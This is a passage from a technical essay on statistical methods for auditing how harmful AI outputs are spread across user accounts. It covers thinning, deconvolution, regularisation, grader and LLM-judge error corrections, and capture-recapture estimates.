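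Directed networks, such as web pages that link to one another, are a closer match to an audit. A researcher who samples pages sees the links going out of them, but not all the links coming in. Each page's incoming links are therefore thinned, and pages with no sampled incoming link still count as zeros. Antunes, Bhamidi and colleagues (2018) used the same penalised estimator for this problem in *Sampling-based Estimation of In-degree Distribution with Applications to Directed Complex Networks*. In one of their examples, with a sampling rate of about 7.5% and a maximum in-degree of 185, the condition number was around 4 × 10⁷⁴.

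Results on other networks were more mixed than those on the social networks. In 30 simulated networks with an average of three incoming links and a power-law tail, sampled at 20%, the estimator recovered most of the distribution, but it was biased at a count of zero and assigned the tail zero probability. It did better when the true distribution fell slowly at low counts, and it worked well for the low counts in a network of Amazon products sampled at 15%. In a network of physics papers sampled at 10%, it overestimated the bulk of the distribution. Antunes and colleagues attribute this to the low sampling rate and the fast decay of the true counts.

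An AI log would probably have all of these difficulties. The estimate at zero is the number of clean accounts, the tail contains the accounts that most need attention, and the counts are likely to drop extremely steeply from the clean bin to the next.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would also make a bad estimate look good in such a log. If 1% of accounts had harmful outputs, an estimate that no account had any would have a distance of only 0.01, better than the result for Friendster's largest communities. A useful test would have to score the affected accounts separately.

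### Smoothness when most accounts are clean

None of these experiments used AI logs, so a hypothetical log can help illustrate what the penalty would do. Of its 100,000 accounts, 98,980 have no harmful outputs, 1,000 have one, and 20 have 50 each, so those 20 accounts received half of all the harmful outputs. A 10% sample should contain about 100 accounts showing one harmful output and about 19 showing two or more. All 19 come from the group of 20, because no other account has more than one harmful output.

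The second difference at zero is 98,980 − 2,000 + 0 = 96,980, and its square is about 9.4 billion. The 20 accounts at 50 contribute only 6 × 20² = 2,400, so the spike at zero dominates the penalty. A λ large enough to smooth the tail will also move accounts out of the clean bin, and one small enough to avoid this may have almost no effect on the tail.

Particle physicists have the same problem when they estimate energy spectra that fall over many orders of magnitude. Kuusela and Stark (2015), in *Shape-constrained uncertainty quantification in unfolding steeply falling elementary particle spectra*, explain that a single second-derivative penalty works badly for these spectra because the true curvature is large at low energies and small at high energies.

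The variance floor δ can distort the estimate more than the penalty does. Zhang and colleagues set δ in their simulations so that the largest variance in C was 20 times the smallest. In this sample, the zero bin holds about 99,880 accounts, so the rule gives a δ of about 5,260. The number of accounts showing exactly five harmful outputs has an expected value and a variance of about 4, but the estimator would treat its variance as more than 5,000. Leaving the 20 accounts out of the estimate would then raise the misfit by only about 0.01, compared with about 19 under Poisson variances. Under this rule, even a slight penalty can outweigh the otherwise overwhelming evidence for the group, and the estimate can drop it entirely.

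With suitable variances, the estimate should still show the group, but spread over a range of counts. Spreading the 20 accounts in a triangle between 30 and 70 harmful outputs lowers their contribution to the penalty from 2,400 to 0.015 and hardly changes the expected sample. The auditor would no longer see that all 20 had exactly 50, but a 10% sample could not have established that.

The simplest way to make the method safer for rare harm would be to leave the clean accounts out of both the misfit and the penalty. This loses no information, because the total fixes N_0 once the other counts are known. Taking the variances from the fitted distribution, with a floor of about one account, would also help.

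The penalty can also act on the logarithm of the number of accounts in each bin. It then depends on ratios, so a smooth hump of 20 accounts incurs the same penalty as one of 20,000 with the same shape. But zero has no logarithm, so the fit has to put at least a small fraction of an account at every count between 1 and 50. Another option is to penalise the absolute values of the differences instead of their squares. A single large jump is then penalised no more than many small ones of the same total size, which suits a distribution with a few abrupt changes. Zhang and colleagues found squared second differences suitable for their networks and warned that other penalties might do worse, but their networks had smooth distributions.

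Wider bins, such as 1, 2–4, 5–19 and 20 or more, let errors of opposite sign cancel, but they add a hidden assumption about how accounts are spread within a bin. In a 10% sample, an account with five harmful outputs has a 59% chance of showing none, and an account with 19 has a 14% chance. The sampling matrix for the 5–19 bin therefore depends on the mix of accounts within it, which the auditor doesn't know. Kuusela and Stark describe the same problem in physics, where analysts use a simulated spectrum in place of the unknown one.

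For the most heavily affected accounts, the auditor can skip the inversion and simply rescale, dividing the observed count by the sampling rate. An account that shows 100 harmful outputs at a sampling rate of 10% probably had about 1,000. The relative error has the same formula as for the total of a whole log, and is about 9% for an account with 1,000 harmful outputs and 30% for one with 100. Antunes and colleagues used rescaling for the tails of their directed networks and the penalised estimator for the rest. Together, the two methods covered the whole range at sampling rates of 15–20%.

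*Inference of Flow Statistics via Packet Sampling in the Internet* (2008) also rescales the tail, and fills in the small and moderate flows using rules of thumb from measurements on several backbone networks. An auditor would need similar outside evidence about accounts with few harmful outputs.

### Other estimators and what they assume

A cruder remedy is to discard the shapes in the singular value decomposition that sampling nearly erases. *Analytical approach to network inference* (2018) uses this truncated decomposition to recover degree distributions from networks with wrongly recorded edges. Truncation assumes that the true distribution consists mainly of the shapes the sampling matrix preserves best, which can be badly wrong for rare harm. Suppose accounts have at most one harmful output and p is 0.1. There are then two shapes, and keeping only the better preserved one fixes the ratio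 of accounts with no harmful outputs to accounts with one. The estimate therefore puts about 47% of accounts at one harmful output, whatever the sample contains.

Maximum likelihood needs no smoothness assumption, and auditors can compute it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM starts from a guess at N. It divides the accounts in each observed bin among the possible true counts, in proportion to how likely each count is under the current guess, then adds up the shares to get a new guess. No estimate can become negative, and the total stays fixed.

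If the procedure runs until it converges, it has much the same problem as direct inversion. In the two-bin log, it gives the naive estimate whenever that estimate has no negative numbers. With more bins, it tends to put all the accounts in spikes at a few isolated counts. Madrid-Padilla, Polson and Scott (2016), in *A deconvolution path for mixtures*, discuss this as a serious disadvantage when the true distribution is smooth. It may matter less for harmful outputs, because a group of heavily affected accounts could really be isolated from the rest. But the positions and sizes of the spikes will still vary a lot from sample to sample.

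Analysts often stop EM early to avoid this, which leaves the estimate close to the initial guess, and it can be very close when the sampling rate is low. Suppose EM starts the two-bin log with equal numbers of accounts in all three bins, and the sample matches its expectation. After four rounds, EM still puts about 5,370 accounts in the two affected bins, when the true number is 900. Kuusela and Stark report that the documentation of a common physics package recommends four rounds, and they see no principled reason for that number. Physicists start from a detailed simulation, which is likely to be a better initial guess than equal numbers in every bin.

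Bradley Efron's log-spline deconvolution gives a smoother estimate. It models the logarithm of the unknown distribution as a flexible curve with a handful of coefficients, fitted by maximum likelihood with a mild penalty. The estimate is always positive, and using few coefficients keeps its variance low. The method assumes that the curve is flexible enough to approximate the true distribution. For harmful outputs, the auditor would have to add a separate spike at zero, and the curve might miss a small group far from the rest.

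Madrid-Padilla and colleagues sort the observations into bins and estimate a separate value of the distribution for each bin. They treat the bin counts as Poisson and penalise squared or absolute differences between neighbouring values of the log distribution. They developed the method for measurements with normally distributed errors and say that it extends easily to other kinds. For an audit, the sampling matrix would replace the normal error model.

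The deconvolution path may be the most useful part of the method for auditors. It is a series of estimates, from nearly flat to very rough, each computed quickly from the one before. An auditor could check whether a conclusion, such as the existence of a group with more than 20 harmful outputs, holds at every plausible level of smoothness. If the group appears only at some of these levels, the conclusion depends on the penalty.

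*Ill-posed problems with counts, the composite link model and penalized likelihood* (Eilers, 2007) had already combined a likelihood for indirectly observed counts with a roughness penalty. Eilers fits the model by repeated weighted regression and chooses the amount of smoothing with Akaike's information criterion. Like Stein's estimate, this criterion balances fit against flexibility. The normal approximation is poor in bins expected to hold only one or two accounts, and the Poisson likelihood avoids it, so this version looks preferable to least squares for rare harm.

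Fitting a parametric family requires the strongest assumption. The negative binomial distribution, for example, has a mean and a shape parameter, which controls how unequal the accounts are. Thinning multiplies the mean by p and leaves the shape unchanged, so the auditor can fit the family to the sample and divide the mean by p, with no matrix to invert. In the table below, 98 accounts of the two-bin log show one harmful output, and the fitted negative binomial matches the sample's mean and variance.

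| Accounts showing two | N_2, constrained fit | N_2, negative binomial | Affected accounts, constrained fit | Affected accounts, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 | 980 | 934 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 900 | 909 |
| 3 | 300 | 127 | 740 | 816 |
| 6 | 547 | 142 | 547 | 738 |

The true values are 100 and 900. The negative binomial estimates vary much less and are never very far off, even though the log doesn't follow that distribution exactly.

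For the log with 20 heavily affected accounts, however, a negative binomial matched to the expected sample in the same way estimates 264 affected accounts, when the true number is 1,020. Its two parameters can't describe both a thousand accounts with one harmful output each and a small group with 50 each. The auditor could discover this problem because the sample contains far more accounts with exactly one observed harmful output than the fitted distribution predicts. With a smaller sample, two families of distributions can fit equally well and still give different estimates for the accounts it missed.

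### Intervals around a regularised estimate

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. It contains the truth in 95% of repeated samples if the estimate is approximately normal and has no bias. Regularisation introduces bias by design, and the standard error doesn't measure it. The interval contains the truth about 83% of the time if the bias equals one standard error, 48% if it equals two, and 15% if it equals three. A stronger penalty increases the bias and shrinks the standard error, so the interval gets narrower while becoming less likely to contain the truth.

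Kuusela and Stark used a simulation of particle jets at the Large Hadron Collider to measure how often nominal 95% intervals contain the truth. They estimated the same spectrum from 1,000 simulated data sets with two standard methods, choosing the amount of regularisation by cross-validation. In the worst bin, the intervals from penalised least squares contained the true value in 32% of cases, and those from EM with early stopping in 64%. With four rounds of EM, the intervals never covered the whole spectrum at once.

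Both methods pulled the estimate towards a simulated spectrum that was slightly wrong. The estimator of Zhang and colleagues doesn't do this, so the exact percentages don't apply to it, but its intervals would have the same defect. Resampling the data wouldn't fix this, because an estimator that always smooths away a feature will do so in every resample.

Kuusela and Stark propose strict bounds as an alternative, which need no single best estimate. The method starts with a range for the expected count in each observed bin, wide enough that all the ranges hold together with 95% confidence. It then considers every possible true distribution whose expected counts fall within those ranges. For any quantity of interest, the interval runs from the smallest to the largest value among these distributions. If the set contains the true distribution, every such interval contains the true value, so coverage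 is at least 95% for all quantities at once. The earlier linear programme found the range of answers in the same way but did not allow for sampling noise.

The two-bin log is small enough to show the result. Suppose that 98 accounts show one harmful output and one account shows two, and that the auditor knows no account has more than two. Treating the bins as independent Poisson counts gives ranges of about 77 to 123 for the first expected value and 0.01 to 6.4 for the second. The bounds are then approximately:

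| Quantity | True value | 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with one harmful output | 800 | 0 to 1,220 |
| Accounts with two | 100 | 1 to 640 |
| Accounts with any | 900 | 430 to 1,220 |
| Total harmful outputs | 1,000 | 770 to 1,350 |

As with the naive estimates, the total is much more certain than its division between the two bins. A penalised estimate would have given a single division, perhaps with a narrow interval around it.

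In the jet simulation, strict bounds contained the whole true spectrum in all 1,000 data sets, so they were wider than 95% confidence required. When Kuusela and Stark required only that the spectrum be positive, the lower bound was zero in every bin. Also requiring the spectrum to decrease throughout and to be convex, meaning that it falls more and more slowly, made the intervals much shorter.

Physicists have good reasons to expect those shapes. An auditor who assumed that the number of accounts falls steadily as harmful outputs per account increase would rule out the 20 accounts with 50 harmful outputs each, since no account in that log has 40. In an audit looking for such groups, positivity may be the only one of these constraints that is safe to impose, and the bounds will be wider as a result.

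## Errors made by the grader

The sampling matrix describes which outputs the auditor sees but does not account for grading errors. Real graders miss some harmful outputs and label some harmless ones as harmful. The sensitivity r, also known as recall, is the probability that the grader labels a harmful output as harmful. The false positive rate f is the probability that it labels a harmless output as harmful. A hit is any output that the grader labels as harmful, rightly or wrongly.

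### A second matrix

Suppose the auditor samples two outputs from each account, and the grader's errors are independent. The number of hits then has these probabilities:

| | None truly harmful | One truly harmful | Both truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hits | (1 − f)² | (1 − f)(1 − r) | (1 − r)² |
| One hit | 2f(1 − f) | r(1 − f) + f(1 − r) | 2r(1 − r) |
| Two hits | f² | rf | r² |

Call this matrix Q. Labelling follows sampling, so for accounts with the same number of outputs and the same number audited, the expected distribution of hits is

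E[N*] = QPN

The mathematics of sampling also covers harmful outputs that the grader misses. If the grader never flags harmless outputs (f = 0), Q is a thinning matrix with rate r, so sampling and labelling together are equivalent to thinning at rate pr. A 10% audit with a grader that catches 80% of harmful outputs is equivalent to an 8% audit. If an auditor reads 60% of outputs with the same grader, the effective rate is 48%, just short of the 50% below which the number of clean accounts becomes hard to estimate.

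False positives make the entries of Q below the diagonal greater than zero, so a hit no longer proves that the account has a harmful output.

### False positives and the average rate

If an account's propensity is θ, the grader labels an audited output from it harmful with probability rθ + f(1 − θ). The first term comes from harmful outputs that the grader catches and the second from harmless ones that it gets wrong. Averaging over the log gives the same formula, with θ now standing for the average rate:

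measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction may hardly matter when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, had security vulnerabilities. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. Its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so the correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the true rate had been 0.1%, the same classifier would have flagged about 5.9% of skills, and nearly 99% of those flags would have been false.

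Dobi and colleagues analysed this problem for Pinterest's measurements. If the true rate θ and the false positive rate f are both 0.1%, about half of all hits are false, and with a sensitivity of 90% the measured rate is 90% too high. Low sensitivity can at most remove all the true hits, whereas the relative error from false positives is about f/θ, which grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. The team therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the hits that influence it most.

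Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. It doesn't always correct because f is an estimate, and subtracting it adds its error to the result. Suppose θ and f are both 0.1%, and people check 10,000 harmless outputs to estimate f. They should find about ten false positives, give or take three. The corrected rate then has a relative error of about 35%, however many outputs the grader labels. Even showing that f is below 0.01%, a tenth of a measured rate of 0.1%, takes about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false positives.

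The outputs that people check should come from the same sampling design as the audit. In the earlier log of one million outputs, a filter had marked 20,000 as suspicious, and 800 of those were harmful. If the grader's false positive rate is 2% on the harmless suspicious outputs and 0.01% on the other harmless ones, f is about 0.05% over the whole log. An auditor who checks 10,000 outputs from each group and pools them without weights would estimate f at about 1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is about 0.14%, so correcting it with that estimate would give a negative rate. Weighting each checked output by the inverse of its selection probability avoids this error. Dobi and colleagues do the same by sending a random subsample of their daily items to human reviewers and reweighting the results.

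### Corrections for language-model judges

Several recent papers apply such corrections to "judges", language models that grade other models' outputs. Their methods all need a calibration set of items labelled by both people and the judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that accounts for error in both the calibration set and the larger sample. The paper tests this method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

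Human labels can also give an estimate without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined would have given a lower variance than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark. Under their condition, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.07% to lower the variance when the true rate is 0.1%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, studied an alternative called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's measured rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and people's labels in the calibration set, so it doesn't need estimates of r or f. They proved that it has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version adjusts the weight given to the judge's labels and relies on the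 human labels if the judge is poor.

The table applies their formulas to a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%. It assumes that people have labelled 100,000 randomly chosen outputs and that the judge has labelled an unlimited number. The human labels alone would give a relative error of 10%.

| False positive rate | Error with Rogan–Gladen | Error with tuned prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
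| 0.01% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 35% | 9.6% |

The tuned method looks clearly better here, but it assumes harm is as common in the calibration set as in the log. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when this assumption fails, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as r and f are the same in both. When harm is rare, the bias can be many times the true rate. Suppose half of the calibration set is harmful, the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs, and f is 0.01%. The judge's harm rate on the calibration set is then about five percentage points below the human reviewers' rate, so the untuned method would estimate a true rate of 0.1% as about 5.1%.

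A random calibration set contains few harmful outputs from which to estimate r, so auditors have a good reason to enrich the set with more of them. But harmful outputs shouldn't make up as much as half of it. With a sensitivity of 90% and θ and f both at 0.1%, the allocation rule of Lee and colleagues gives about 53 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, objects to reusing one calibration set for several models. In his test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With shared calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected labels also put Gemma behind, but by less. Both judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnifies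 any such mismatch by a factor of 1/(r − f). Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap, at about 14 points.

A developer comparing harm rates before and after a release should recalibrate the grader on the new model's outputs. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity (r), its false positive rate (f) and r − f with confidence intervals, and treating a low r − f as a warning. That warning isn't enough when harm is rare. A grader with an r of 90% and an f of 0.1% has an r − f of almost 0.9, but if 0.1% of outputs are harmful, about half of those it flags are harmless.

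Some auditors only need to know whether the rate exceeds a limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does not correct the measured rate but changes the limit to f + (r − f)α. With the same grader, a limit of 0.1% becomes about 0.19%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood, using a small set of outputs with human labels and a large set with only the grader's labels.

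### False hits in the count distribution

A correct average rate doesn't repair the count distribution. Take a million accounts with no harmful outputs, and suppose the grader labels ten outputs from each with independent errors. These are the expected numbers of accounts with false hits:

| False positive rate | One false hit | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 999 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 9,910 | 45 | 0.1 |
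| 1% | 91,400 | 4,150 | 112 |

With a false positive rate of f = 0.01%, about 1,000 accounts look affected in a log where none are. If the ten outputs graded per account are a 10% sample, inverting P to correct for sampling raises the estimate to roughly 10,000 accounts. Without also using Q to correct for the grader's errors, inverting P can at best recover the distribution of hits the grader would have produced from the whole log.

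Grader errors mostly distort the estimates for accounts with few harmful outputs. With independent errors and f = 0.01%, an account with two hits in ten outputs is very probably a real finding, and grader errors can't explain a group of accounts with five hits each. But the estimated number of accounts with exactly one harmful output depends heavily on f. If f could be 20% higher or lower, the figure of 999 could be too.

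An account's hits need to be judged against the number of its outputs that were audited. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a harmless account with 50,000 audited outputs should show about five false hits. Ranking accounts by hits alone would put the heaviest users at the top even if none of them had received anything harmful.

### Errors that repeat within an account

It is doubtful that the grader's errors are independent, because users tend to return to the same subjects. A grader that mistakes one scene of a crime novel for a real threat will probably misread the next scene too. Dobi and colleagues report that their false positives are rarely benign content and typically fall close to the policy line. Such content would also tend to cluster by user.

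If the million harmless accounts still have an average f of 0.01%, but all the errors fall on 200 accounts where the grader is wrong half the time, the total is still 1,000 false hits. About 198 of those accounts would show two or more, typically five. An auditor who divides by a sampling rate of 10% would conclude that 200 accounts had received about 50 harmful outputs each.

The auditor has to check two or more outputs from the same account to tell whether the grader's errors are independent or repeat within an account. Single outputs aren't enough, because the false-positive rate f is 0.01% in both cases. After one false hit, the chance that the account's next output is also a false hit is 0.01% if errors are independent and 50% if they repeat. It would also help to have people read the hits in every account with at least two, which is about 1,000 outputs here.

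The grader can also miss the same kind of harm repeatedly. If it fails to detect harm written in one group's slang, all of that group's accounts may look clean, and a larger sample won't change that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used in production to check agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and on one data set it reported no defects. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true defect rate.

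Repeated errors also make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It calculated intervals by resampling whole papers, which kept related pairs together. An auditor could likewise resample whole accounts. This gives a more realistic interval but doesn't remove the bias, because the correction still assumes the same r and f everywhere.

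### Why wrong labels can cost more than missing ones

Polyanskiy and colleagues, whose theorem on skipped poll questions gave the threshold at one half, also studied respondents who answer every question but lie on each one with probability ε. In an audit, the grader would label all d outputs of every account and get each label wrong with probability ε, in either direction. The number of accounts needed to estimate the share of clean accounts to within δ is about

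exp(c · [ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · d · ln²(1/δ)]^(1/3))

They determined the constant c only to within a fixed range. When labels are missing, a fixed number of accounts is enough however many outputs, d, each account has. The important difference when labels are wrong is that the required number of accounts grows faster than any power of d. Multiplying d by eight roughly squares it. De and colleagues independently proved matching bounds.

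When some labels are missing, the harmful labels that remain can still be trusted, but every wrong label adds noise. If the grader mislabels each output with probability ε = 1%, an account with 1,000 harmless outputs will have about ten labeled harmful, give or take three. An account with three harmful outputs among its 1,000 will have about 13, so the two are hard to tell apart. De and colleagues note that the matrix describing these errors is too poorly conditioned to invert directly. For d outputs, its condition number in the 1-norm is (1 − 2ε)⁻ᵈ, which for ε = 1% is about 1.2 with ten outputs, 7.5 with 100 and 600 million with 1,000.

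A real grader's errors are asymmetric, which helps a great deal when harm is rare. A grader might miss 10% of harmful outputs but have a false positive rate of only 0.01%. A clean account with 1,000 audited outputs would then have 0.1 false positives on average, and inverting Q would magnify its noise by a factor of only about 1.25. Each harmful output in the sample multiplies the noise by about another 1.2. The problem described by the theorem therefore becomes serious when the false positive rate times the number of audited outputs per account approaches one. Real errors can also be worse than the theorem allows, since it assumes that they are independent and that ε is known.

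### Severity scales

Many graders rate severity instead of giving a yes or no. A confusion matrix M then describes the grader's errors, where M(i, j) is the probability that the grader assigns level i to an output whose true level is j. If s lists the true shares of outputs at each level, the expected reported shares are Ms, and the auditor has to invert M to recover s. With two levels, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

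The inversion needs the whole matrix. The Claude study described earlier tested for agreement to within one step, which is not enough because a grader that rated every mild case as moderate could pass.

Inversion also fails if the grader can't tell neighbouring levels apart, because their columns in M are then almost equal. Suppose a grader calls 60% of severe outputs severe, but also 50% of moderate ones. Among outputs at these two levels, a one-percentage-point error in the reported share of severe cases becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. Long scales seem especially prone to this. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but reliably distinguished only three levels of quality.

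*Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (Bunse, Moreo and colleagues, 2023) stabilised the inversion with the same penalty on squared second differences that Zhang and colleagues used for networks. The paper tested this on book reviews rated one to five stars and on telescope recordings in 12 energy classes. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true distributions, scaled from 0 to 1, for samples with realistic class shares.

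| Method | Reviews, 5 levels | Telescope, 12 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the classifier's labels | 0.0295 | 0.0574 |
| Inverting the confusion matrix | 0.0166 | 0.0211 |
| Inverting with the penalty | 0.0166 | 0.0140 |

Inversion worked much better than counting in both cases, but the smoothing penalty helped only when there were 12 levels. The results were similar with the classifier's probabilities instead of its definite labels. Most severity scales have four or five levels, so auditors may gain little from smoothing.

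Penalizing jagged estimates may make them less accurate, because harm isn't spread smoothly over severity levels. Bunse and colleagues measure jaggedness by adding up the squared second differences of a distribution and scaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. Star ratings in 28 categories of Amazon products scored between 0.007 and 0.037. A log with 99.9% of outputs at "none" and the rest spread over three harmful levels would score about 0.2, nearly all of it from the drop after "none". As with the count distribution, the auditor would have to leave the harmless outputs out of the penalty. The auditor could instead merge levels that the grader confuses and report fewer of them.

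## When the sampling design is unknown or partly observed

The methods described so far all need the sampling matrix. Zhang and colleagues can write it down because the designer of a network study sets its sampling rules, and a developer who draws its own random sample can do the same. But an outside auditor who receives a file of outputs may not know what fraction of the log it represents, and nobody knows exactly what fraction of harmful outputs users report.

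### An unknown sampling rate

Suppose every output entered the sample independently with the same probability p, but the auditor doesn't know p. The count distribution is then not identifiable. To prove this, take any log N and sample it at 10%. Then make a second log by turning each harmful output of the first into a harmless one with probability one half, and sample the second log at 20%. Successive thinning rates multiply, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Writing P_p for thinning at rate p,

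P_0.2 (P_0.5 N) = P_0.1 N

The two samples have identical probability distributions, although the second log has only about half as many harmful outputs, so sampling more accounts can't help distinguish the logs. The table shows five logs of 10,000 accounts, including the earlier two-bin log in the third row. In every case, 98 accounts should show one harmful output and one account should show two.

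| Sampling rate | Accounts with none | With one | With two | Total harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 8,400 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 9,100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 9,525 | 450 | 25 | 500 |
| 100% | 9,901 | 98 | 1 | 100 |

The rate must be at least 2%, because a lower rate would require a negative number of accounts with one harmful output. The data therefore narrow the total only to a fifty-fold range.

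Some conclusions don't depend on the sampling rate p. If an auditor knows that p was the same in two months, the ratio of harmful outputs found in the two samples estimates the ratio of the true totals. The auditor can also estimate how concentrated harmful outputs are among accounts. Dividing the average of j(j − 1) by the square of the average of j removes p, because thinning multiplies both by p². The result is 2 for all five logs, and it would be about 1 if harmful outputs had fallen on accounts at random. But in a sample this small, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the one account with two sampled harmful outputs.

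### What a parametric model adds

A parametric model can make p identifiable by ruling out the competing logs. In the simplest model, every account has the same number n of harmful outputs. The number observed for each account then has mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the variance divided by the mean is 1 − p.

This works badly when p is small. The mean is 1 both for n = 10 and p = 10% and for n = 20 and p = 5%, while the variances are 0.9 and 0.95. An auditor needs roughly 2,500 accounts before that difference in variance is twice its standard error, and roughly 300,000 to distinguish n = 100 and p = 1% from n = 200 and p = 0.5%. As p falls and n rises with np fixed, the binomial distribution approaches a Poisson distribution that depends only on np, from which n and p cannot be recovered separately.

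Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem*, trace this problem to Ronald Fisher, who suggested in 1941 using the largest observed count as the estimate of n. This estimate is correct given enough data, but the amount needed can be very large. If each account has n = 20 harmful outputs and each output has a p = 10% chance of being observed, it takes more than 900,000 accounts to have an even chance that at least one shows more than half of its harmful outputs. Bayesian estimators, which combine the data with prior assumptions about n and p, do much better. Schneider and colleagues proved that a large class of them converges on the true n if the number of accounts grows slightly faster than n⁶. Their simulations suggest that it must grow at least as fast as n⁴, so doubling n would take about 16 times as many accounts.

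They used the method to count fluorescent markers in microscope images, where the clusters were of similar size and the physics of fading markers supplied extra information. AI logs have neither advantage, and the counts surely differ between accounts. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the sample would be Poisson with mean μp, so we could estimate the product μp but not p itself. A negative binomial model has the same problem, because thinning changes its mean but not its shape parameter. A family of distributions identifies p only if it excludes the thinned versions of its own members, and we can't tell from a single sample whether that exclusion is right.

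### Repeated audits

A second audit of the same log provides better information. Suppose an auditor draws two independent samples at the same unknown rate and counts the harmful outputs each account shows in both. For an account with j harmful outputs, the two counts have an expected sum of 2jp, and the expected square of their difference is 2jp(1 − p). Adding over accounts gives

p ≈ 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (sum of all counts)

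In *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, Royle (2004) developed a fuller version for animal surveys, in which observers count animals at many sites. His model treats the true number of animals at each site as a draw from a common distribution, such as a Poisson. In an audit, accounts would correspond to sites and harmful outputs to animals.

For the two-bin log at a true rate of 10%, the formula gives the right answer on average, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Two audits that find 100 harmful outputs each would then be compatible with totals from about 600 to 3,000. This range is wide, but much narrower than a single audit allows.

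The method is also sensitive to duplicate entries. If each audit enters 2% of its findings twice, the estimated rate falls from 10% to about 6%, and the estimated total rises from 1,000 to about 1,600. If each enters 5% twice, the estimated rate is about 1% and the estimated total is over 10,000. Comparing two successive weeks instead of auditing one log twice can give even worse estimates. If an account's weekly counts vary like independent Poisson draws around a stable level, the formula gives a rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

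*On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (Link, Schofield and colleagues, 2018) found the same weakness in wildlife surveys. Double counting and changes in population size or detection probability each produced large biases, even when the violations were so small that goodness-of-fit tests would probably miss them. The paper recommends collecting more data on detection, such as recaptures of marked animals. *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data* (Barker, Schofield and colleagues, 2018) gives similar advice to anyone who needs absolute numbers.

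Auditors can easily follow this advice when logged outputs have identifiers. Two 10% samples of one million outputs should share about 10,000 outputs, and auditors can estimate p from the size of this overlap with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A developer can make this simpler by disclosing how many outputs the log contains. Both methods work only if harmful outputs were as likely as harmless ones to enter the sample.

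### When some harm is harder to find

Suppose an auditor reviews the same log six times, records how many of the reviews caught each harmful conversation, and wants to estimate how many such conversations all six missed. Ecologists use capture–recapture methods for the same problem, estimating how many animals they never trapped. If every harmful conversation had the same chance of being caught, the auditor could estimate that chance from the pattern of catches, and then estimate the number missed. But blatant harm is easier to spot than subtle harm, so the chance varies between conversations.

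*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) shows that when detection probabilities vary, reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even very large samples don't resolve this. If a conversation can be caught at most six times, its chances of being caught once, twice and so on depend only on the first six moments of the distribution of detection probabilities. If a second distribution has moments that are all 10% smaller, each of those chances is also 10% smaller, so the proportions of caught conversations that were caught once, twice and so on stay the same. The two distributions differ only in the share of conversations that are never caught, which the auditor can't observe.

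*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two animal populations, one with detection probabilities spread evenly from about 1% to 76% and the other with three distinct levels. Six rounds of trapping produce identical patterns among the animals caught, but for every 100 of these, the first model implies 22 uncaught animals and the second 15. In another example, with five rounds, two standard models that only an extremely large sample could tell apart put the number missed at 83 and 156. The gap in the first example arises even though every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. Animals that no trap can catch would add to the total without affecting the data.

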